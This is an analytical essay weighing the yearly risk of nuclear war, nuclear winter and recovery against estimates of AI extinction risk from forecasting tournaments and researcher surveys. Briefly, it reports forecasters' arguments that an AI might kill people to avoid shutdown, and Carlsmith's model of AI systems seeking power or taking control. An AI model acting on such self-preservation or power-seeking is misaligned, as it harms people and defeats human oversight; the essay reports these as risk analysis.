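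| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | × 1.5 | 30% | × 1.2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | × 1.4 | 6.5% | no change |

An invasion of Taiwan stands out because the experts considered it both fairly likely and very dangerous. Multiplying 25% by 2.3 suggests that more than half of the total risk they estimated lies in futures where China invades Taiwan before 2030. Yet they typically gave only a 10% to 15% chance that a war between China and the United States would be the main cause of a catastrophe. The question didn't ask about cause and effect, so they may have seen an invasion as a sign of wider disorder. Their answers may also be inconsistent.

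Many hypothetical events would not have changed the median participant's forecast, including summits between hostile countries and an accidental nuclear explosion. About 15% of participants thought such an accident would lower the risk by frightening governments into action. The median participant also would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will undermine deterrence by finding submarines, but the question covered only developments before 2030 and did not specify a sudden breakthrough that exposed a whole fleet.

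### Policies that could halve the risk

Participants in the second survey considered six policies for reducing the risk, and this time they were told to count only changes in risk that the policy itself would cause. The most popular was a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk to each other in a crisis, even after cyberattacks or physical damage. The second most popular was a "failsafe review", in which each of these states would look for ways its own systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch and plan how to prevent them.

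| Policy | Fall in risk (experts) | Fall in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Nuclear-armed states ratify the test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
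| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

These policies partly meet Macias's demand for another way out of nuclear danger. The experts estimated that the policies would halve the danger without advanced AI. Politics is the main obstacle, since even the policy most likely to be adopted had only a one-in-five chance. Sceptics of the network also pointed out that some states already ignore their hotlines and might use a new one to spread false information.

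Funding could reduce the risk a little. The median expert thought that giving a non-profit $500 million to promote the communications network would raise the network's chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. If the network cuts the risk by a quarter, those ten extra percentage points would reduce the expected risk by about 2.5%, from the experts' 5% to just under 4.9%.

### Why the estimates differ

Rodriguez's combined estimate was 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The first figure is more than four times the experts' 0.24%. Part of the gap exists because Rodriguez included wars that kill far fewer than 10 million people.

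The 2024 study gives two ways to measure how much the choice of event matters, with different results. The experts' estimates for a deliberate attack or a mistaken launch before 2030 add up to about 0.4% a year. By that measure, moving from any nuclear use to a catastrophe lowers the rate by less than half and explains only part of the gap. But the experts also thought that a deliberate attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to only about 20%, four times their original 5%. If only one nuclear attack in five leads to catastrophe, a 5% chance of catastrophe implies a 25% chance of attack by 2045, or about 1.4% a year, which would explain the whole gap. Both calculations combine medians from separate questions, so neither is exact.

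Rodriguez's sources show how much of the difference is plain disagreement:

| Source | Event | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record | Any nuclear war | 1.4% |
| Expert survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Expert survey, 2008 | Nuclear war that kills at least 1 million people | 0.39% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | Nuclear attack by a state that kills anyone | 0.40% |
| Near-miss model, 2013 | Accidental US-Russia nuclear war | 0.9% |
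| Expert survey, 2015 | US-Russia nuclear war | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | US-Russia nuclear war | 0.01% |

Her 1.1% is close to the average of the first four rows, and her 0.38% is close to the average of the last three. Half of the 1.1% comes from the 2005 survey, whose ten-year forecast period passed without an attack. Without that survey and the historical rate she distrusted, the average falls to about 0.4%.

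The last three rows all concern war between the United States and Russia, but the highest estimate is 90 times the lowest. Differences in definition can't explain the gap, because the highest estimate covers only accidental wars and so should be smaller than the others. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% covered only the period before 2021, so it may have been reasonable then but too low now.

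### Where the 2% figure comes from

Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, published in April 2026, reported a much higher estimate. David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, told a conference in Erlangen, Germany, in March 2026 that the chance of nuclear war had risen from 1% to about 2% a year. He described 35 years as the "half-life of humanity".

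Gross explained his reasoning in an interview with Scientific American, *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*. He started from a 1% figure that he attributed to serious experts of the twentieth century. He doubled it to 2% because the arms control treaties were gone, more countries had or wanted nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed Russia was fighting a major war in Europe. According to Seddon, a journalist at LADbible, Gross told another publication that the result was "not a rigorous estimate".

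These are good reasons to think the risk has risen, but they don't show that it has doubled. Doubling also carries over any error in the original 1% estimate. Gross's figure implies a 35% chance of nuclear war by 2045, compared with the experts' estimate of a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

Gross's figure of 35 years is also easy to misread. If the chance of nuclear war is 2% a year, the chance that one has happened passes one half after about 35 years, but the average wait is 50 years. Gross told his interviewer that 35 years might be the mean lifetime of the interviewer's young sons, which confuses the 35-year point with the average wait and assumes that a nuclear war would kill them. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported the estimate as a warning that humanity could face an existential catastrophe within roughly 35 years, which is a much stronger claim than a 2% yearly chance of nuclear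 war.

### The situation at the end of 2026

The political changes that worry Gross are real. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* explains that it capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

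DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that by late September the two countries had still not begun to negotiate a replacement. Losing inspections may prove as dangerous as losing the limits, because a government that can't check its rival's arsenal has a reason to plan for the worst.

The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the latest count by the Federation of American Scientists, down from a peak of some 70,000, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warned that the total was about to rise. France plans to enlarge its arsenal of nearly 300 warheads and has stopped publishing its size, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. However, the number of warheads is a poor guide to the chance of war, since the world avoided nuclear war when it had nearly six times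 as many.

The wars and crises are more worrying. Russia has used nuclear threats to influence the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 it widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and aircraft in May 2025. The United States and Israel, both nuclear powers, went to war with Iran in 2026. Three quarters of South Koreans now want their country to acquire nuclear weapons, according to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

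Some better news came in November, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A joint statement doesn't replace the lost limits or inspections, and the median participant in the 2024 study expected summits to make no difference.

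People often cite the Doomsday Clock as a measure of nuclear risk. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) set the clock closer to midnight than ever before. A board of experts chooses the time after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates.

The Doomsday Clock is a warning and can't be converted into a probability, because no fixed scale links its seconds to percentages and midnight doesn't stand for a particular event by a particular date. It also covers climate change, biotechnology and AI as well as nuclear war. Pappas, in *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight*, named unregulated AI and "mirror life", a possible product of synthetic biology, among the threats behind the latest move. The clock can miss the most dangerous moments. It stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis because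 the board did not change it in time.

Since New START expired, there have been fewer forecasts of nuclear war than warnings about it. The best-known forecast is Gross's estimate of 2%. In July, he and two other laureates warned again that the risk of nuclear war is growing, at a meeting reported by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). Neither his estimate nor their warning can replace a repeat of the 2024 survey.

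In the older survey, the experts thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, to about 15% by 2045, or 0.8% a year. The events of 2026 are less alarming than such a war, so unless the experts have changed their minds about much else, they would probably now put the yearly risk above 0.24% but well below 0.8%.

### Luck or deterrence

Deterrence theorists think the world has avoided nuclear war because nuclear weapons make it irrational to start one. If this is right, treating each year without nuclear war since 1945 as luck overstates the danger. Rodriguez found deterrence persuasive, but she worried that leaders might misjudge the risks or ignore them.

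Deterrence also gives less protection against mistakes such as false alarms. Even careful strategists don't always favour peace. According to Scientific American, John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it became stronger. Deterrence is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates, but it works only while each side trusts that it can retaliate and its leaders have time to recognise a false alarm.

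### How much the forecasts can support

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, but they have almost no such feedback on nuclear war. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton brought together 36 participants, including forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on particular countries, to test how much this matters for *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

Participants in three workshops in 2024 considered crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each scenario was set in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through five further stages: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

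For one of the China scenarios, the highest estimate of the chance of reaching the last stage was about 100 billion billion times the lowest. Such differences arise partly because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, whereas someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion. The most extreme gaps also exaggerate the disagreement, since people who give very tiny probabilities probably all mean that the event is practically impossible.

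The participants often said that escalation was hard to predict, but they gave more confident estimates than that suggests. On average, their estimates implied that if a crisis did end in a nuclear attack on an American state, there was a 70% to 75% chance that it would escalate by the route they thought most likely. Yet they disagreed about which route that was, choosing at least five different ones for each scenario. Nuclear specialists and forecasters did not differ systematically in how likely they thought escalation was.

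Kwong and colleagues still think such forecasts are useful, because people who disagree about the overall risk can agree on where to reduce it. The estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert. Governments may therefore need to act to prevent alerts much earlier in a crisis than they usually plan to.

Forecasts already affect policy, so false precision can do harm. In the autumn of 2022, American intelligence reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian troops surrounded Russian forces in Kherson. The encirclement never happened, but the estimate contributed to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using nuclear weapons. The episode also shows that the danger in a particular month may be very different from the yearly average.

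Kwong and colleagues advise forecasters to give no more than one significant figure and to state the uncertainty prominently. They want decision-makers to see the range of individual estimates behind any consensus. In 2024, the middle half of experts' estimates of the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe ranged from about 0.05% to 1%. Over a ten-year delay in building superintelligence, that means a risk of about 0.5% to nearly 10%.

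## How much a nuclear war would destroy, and whether humanity would recover

Suppose delaying superintelligence by ten years means accepting a 5% chance of nuclear war. Whether safer AI is worth that risk depends on what the war would do. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, a nuclear war is as bad as extinction only if its damage is permanent. If the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, the war would be one of the worst events in history but would leave most of the human future intact. If they never recovered, avoiding the war might justify a considerable risk from AI.

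For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the number of deaths matters more than whether humanity would recover. A nuclear war could kill anywhere from tens of millions to more than 5 billion people, depending largely on whether smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide.

### Deaths from the explosions

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues published estimates for six nuclear wars of different sizes. The largest is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with 4,400 weapons aimed at cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain. Each weapon is nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the explosions kill 360 million people.

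This is close to a worst case. New START allowed the United States and Russia to deploy only 3,100 strategic warheads between them. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, considers it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it. The review's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. Rethink Priorities also thinks both countries are more inclined to target each other's nuclear forces than cities, though neither could be sure the other would do so.

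If 2,000 warheads each killed as many people as in Xia's scenario, the explosions would kill about 160 million people. If half of the warheads hit remote missile silos instead, the explosions would kill about 80 million, not counting fallout.

### From burning cities to famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings far from the centre, and the blast starts more fires among the rubble. Where there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a powerful column of hot air and sooty smoke upwards. Rain and snow wash soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks.

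Joshua Coupe, then a doctoral student at Rutgers, told the Earth science magazine Eos how soot can avoid being washed out by rain. The soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which rises and carries the soot into the stratosphere. There it can stay for years, spreading around the world and cooling the surface.

Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose in this way, so the process is real. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in Xia's study sends up 250 times as much.

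Xia and her colleagues put each amount of soot into a climate model, then used the results to estimate changes in crops and fisheries. In the smallest war, the average temperature over farmland falls by up to 1.5°C, and in the largest by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder during the last ice age. Calories from the main crops fall by 7% in the smallest war and by about 90% in the largest. Sea fishing can't replace the lost calories, because it provides only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

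| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 × 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 × 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 × 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 × 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
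| India and Pakistan | 500 × 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, allies and Russia | 4,400 × 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. It also assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that all international food trade stops.

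After the smallest war, people would go hungry because trade stops rather than because of the cold. By the study's figures, stopping trade in 2010 without any war would have left about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough food. Fewer would go hungry after the war, but only because people would eat some of the grain grown for livestock. If countries shared food evenly, everyone could eat normally after the smallest war. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people also ate all the grain grown for livestock and wasted nothing. Only the war with Russia would leave too little food no matter how evenly people shared it.

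New sources of food might make up for even that shortage. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026), written with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, cites research finding that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them. People would move crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed, build greenhouses and grow protein in industrial tanks. But shortages of fertiliser and pesticides would reduce harvests further, and nobody has a clear plan for keeping trade going. Xia's figures therefore show what could happen if governments responded badly, which is a real possibility.

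### Whether the soot would rise high enough

The main challenge to these estimates comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, studied a war like the smallest in the table. Earlier researchers had assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues instead simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

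When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, their model showed about as much global cooling as earlier studies had predicted. So the two groups largely agree about what soot would do at that height, but disagree about how much would get there.

The climate effects of a regional nuclear war may depend on how much fuel there is to burn. Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues (2020) simulated this at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the average global climate did not change. When 100 fires burned 160 kilograms per square metre at the same time, like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The cooling lasted about four years,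 compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

*Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) found that smoke rises higher in still, humid air, and its simulated fires sent smoke much higher than the Los Alamos simulations did. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses in the smoke column, and this heat lifts the smoke. Tarshish and Romps argued in 2022 that the Los Alamos result was unreliable because the simulations left out this heat.

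Nobody knows how readily a modern city would produce a firestorm. Only two cities have suffered a nuclear attack, and Hiroshima had a firestorm while Nagasaki did not. Modern cities also contain different materials from those of 1945. *COMBUST* (2025), a set of estimates of how much burnable material American buildings contain, should help reduce this uncertainty.

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because even a successful first strike would be self-defeating if burning an enemy's cities also starved the attacker's own population.

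That is a reason to check the laboratories' work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. The Livermore study also doesn't fit the pattern well, since it found that severe fires could cool the climate. Jehn makes a better complaint, that outside researchers can't easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code. Jehn also notes that critics have accused the university group of making overly pessimistic assumptions, and that many studies of nuclear winter reuse the same few simulations.

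The Los Alamos study did not simulate a war between the United States and Russia, and it is much less reassuring about one. Even if only a tenth of Xia's 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, the result would be close to the second row of the table, where more than 900 million people run out of food.

### The assessments of 2025 and 2026

The National Academies committee did not side with either group. It found the most uncertainty at the start and end of the causal chain, in how cities would burn and how people would respond to the damage. It did no modelling of its own and did not consider fallout. It recommended that several teams run different models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

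The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 study that used a British climate model to simulate a regional nuclear war. The Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of about 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects last about six years. Evidence for this cooling now depends less on one American model, but a climate model can't determine how much soot a burning city would send up.

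Other recent work looks at harms besides the cold. At Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), speakers warned that a nuclear war would disrupt supply chains far from the fighting. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that ozone damage from a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, spread over a century. Famine could kill far more people.

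The next major assessment will come from the United Nations, which last studied the subject in 1988. A panel of 21 independent scientists will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

### What the survivors would build

Even the largest war in Xia's study would leave more than a billion people alive. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, Australia because its wheat harvest would hold up. Macias and Wagner agree that humanity would survive but disagree about what kind of civilisation would follow.

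Macias expects recovery to fail because militarised states would keep fighting nuclear wars. He thinks every technological civilisation acquires nuclear weapons before it has institutions fit to control them, so rebuilding would only recreate the problem. If major wars came at random, averaging one every 150 years as in his example, the chance of getting the 1,000 peaceful years needed for recovery would be about 0.1%.

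But a society that had fallen far enough to need 1,000 years to recover would probably have no working nuclear arsenal for much of that time. A society that could keep fighting nuclear wars would still have advanced industry, so it would have less to rebuild. Macias could point to North Korea, which is poor, repressive and nuclear-armed, but he would still need to explain why such states would dominate the world for centuries.

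Wagner agrees that a war would do lasting damage. He considers the chance of recovery less comforting than it first appears, but "still worth something", because survivors could try again, which extinction would rule out. He notes that competition with richer countries pushed China and Russia to abandon central planning. The same pressure might weaken militarised states after a war, though Wagner admits that democracy's advantage over dictatorship has been less decisive than capitalism's over central planning.

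Published work mostly supports Wagner on survival. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that civilisation would probably recover even from a disaster that killed 99% of people. One of his worries was that reindustrialising would be harder after people had used up the most easily mined coal. Nobody can test his judgement about recovery, since no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

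Some experts have been less optimistic. According to Rethink Priorities, the 2008 survey that put the yearly risk of a nuclear war killing at least a million people at 0.39% also implied a 0.12% risk of one killing at least a billion and a 0.011% risk of one causing extinction. Dividing these figures suggests that extinction would follow about 3% of wars that kill at least a million people and 9% of those that kill at least a billion. These percentages are rough because the figures come from separate questions.

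### Putting a war and extinction on one scale

To compare nuclear war with extinction, let *f* be the fraction of humanity's expected long-run value that a nuclear war would destroy. Extinction has an *f* of 100%, and a war followed by complete recovery has an *f* close to zero. Multiplying *f* by the yearly probability of war, *h*, gives the yearly risk of extinction that would be equally bad:

extinction-equivalent hazard = *h* × *f*

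If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and *f* is 5%, the extinction-equivalent hazard is 0.05% a year. The following invented numbers show how an *f* of about 5% could arise:

| Result of the war | Chance | Long-run value lost | Contribution to *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Lasting tyranny or stagnation | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Recovery with minor lasting damage | 94% | 1% | 0.9% |

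Someone who shares Macias's pessimism might put the probability of lasting tyranny or stagnation at 50%, which would raise *f* to about 31%. Wagner gave no figure, but his hope of a second chance implies a much lower one.

A war could also reduce the value of the future by making later AI more dangerous. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 15% without a nuclear war and 25% after one, because harsher governments build it. The chance of surviving AI then falls from 85% to 75%, so the war destroys about 12% of humanity's expected future even if the survivors rebuild everything else. This is the most plausible way for Macias's argument to produce a large *f*, but it depends on how much worse those governments would be at building AI safely.

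Estimates of *f* vary more than estimates of the chance of war. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.001% a year. Dividing that by the experts' 0.24% yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe gives an *f* of only about 0.4%.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | *f* = 0.4% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.001% | 0.012% | 0.072% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

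The yearly risk and *f* must refer to the same kind of war. Gross's 2%, for example, covers any nuclear war, including small ones that would do little lasting harm, so the *f* used with it should be lower than the *f* used with a figure that covers only catastrophes.

Someone who counts only people now living can replace *f* with the share of them who would die. In the largest war Xia models, that share is about 80% if the famine happens and about 5% if only the explosions kill. For that person, nuclear war could matter about 15 times as much if soot reaches the stratosphere.

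## How large AI risk is, and what waiting would buy

Estimates of nuclear risk and AI risk usually come from different people, who may differ in temperament as much as in knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about both risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general.

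Over four stages, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Outcomes in 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes, so it scored the long-range questions by how well each participant predicted the others' answers.

A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, or about 800 million people today. "Extinction" included the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear figures come from a companion post by the institute.

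| Chance by 2100 | From AI | From nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, experts | 3% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Experts thought AI was more likely to cause either one, by a factor of 1.5 for catastrophe and more than five for extinction. The superforecasters' ranking reverses because they thought few nuclear catastrophes would kill everyone. Their medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 18% of AI catastrophes.

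The experts' ranking of the two catastrophe risks is less reliable than it looks, because a different group estimated each one. About 30 AI experts gave the AI figure and 13 nuclear experts gave the nuclear figure, and specialists may overrate the danger they chose to study. Experts from other fields also put nuclear catastrophe at 8%, so the nuclear figure hardly depended on who answered. The AI figure probably did depend on that, since experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI more than about anything else.

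Even the largest war in Xia's study kills only 360 million people through explosions, so a nuclear war would probably have to cause a famine to reach the high threshold. The institute found that doubts about nuclear winter were a major reason for disagreement. Some participants also listed nuclear weapons among the means an AI might use to kill people, so the two columns may include some of the same deaths.

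### Why the two groups disagreed

Some of the disagreement about AI concerned whether AGI would arrive at all. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so different expectations about timing explain only a small part of the gap.

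The rest came from disagreements about what advanced AI would do. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that an AI might kill people to avoid being shut down, or might use up resources that people need to survive. They also thought that companies would hand control to AI because it was efficient, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

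The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds. Readers of the announcement pointed to problems with the sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

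Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on the format people answer in. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this.

Superforecasters' nuclear forecasts have a similar problem. They put the chance of a nuclear war that kills 800 million people by 2100 at 4%, or about 0.05% a year. In the 2024 nuclear study, superforecasters gave the same yearly rate for a war that kills 10 million, which should be considerably more likely.

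### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

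These errors don't prove that the experts were right about extinction. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts made larger errors than superforecasters on some, such as the price of green hydrogen and the growth of carbon capture. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk.

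The errors do weaken any low estimate of AI risk that assumed slow progress. The superforecasters' 1% estimate, which was conditional on AGI by 2070, is therefore a better guide to their view of the danger than their headline 0.38%. Superforecasters also no longer predict slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

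The institute asked about catastrophe again in May and June 2026, using a new panel and the same threshold of 10% of humanity. This time it described two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

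| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI advances rapidly, and about 30% if it advances slowly. So whether the median expert sees AI as a bigger risk than all other dangers combined depends on how fast AI advances.

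Much higher figures usually refer to much smaller disasters. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

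### Older rankings of the two dangers

Ord ranked the two dangers in *The Precipice* two years before the tournament, and put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six. A conference survey that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 had also covered both. Hadshar and the institute list these estimates beside their own:

| Source | AI | Nuclear war | AI risk as a multiple of nuclear risk |
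|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 (extinction by 2100) | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe by 2120) | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5 |
| Experts, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |

All four sources rate AI a greater threat to human survival than nuclear war. Three of them put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war, even though their estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 13. One reason may be that people in the tournament who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages. But anyone deciding how long to delay AI needs the percentages too, because a fivefold difference between two tiny risks would matter little.

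Ord's ratio stands out mainly because his nuclear estimate is low, which he attributes to the lack of a known path from nuclear war to extinction. His definition, unlike the tournament's, also covers permanent disasters with survivors, such as an AI taking control of the world but keeping people alive.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. He gave a 65% chance that AI able to plan and act strategically would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to use it. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive, and a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in ways that did enormous damage. The product is about 14%. After allowing for the chance that people would regain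 control, he put the risk at 5%.

This method makes it easier to see how new evidence should change the result. Someone who now considers the first step certain, but agrees with Carlsmith about the rest, should put the risk at about 7.7% instead of 5%. The remaining steps concern incentives, the difficulty of alignment and people's ability to respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about these.

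### What AI researchers expect

The largest recent survey of AI researchers is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016. The respondents had published in leading journals or at leading conferences. AI Impacts collected their answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026.

In a survey, researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% and the mean about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. He takes this to show that the field can't agree on anything,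 although the nuclear experts' answers in 2024 were almost as widely spread.

The median had been 5% a year earlier, but the typical researcher did not necessarily become twice as worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people near the middle change their answers.

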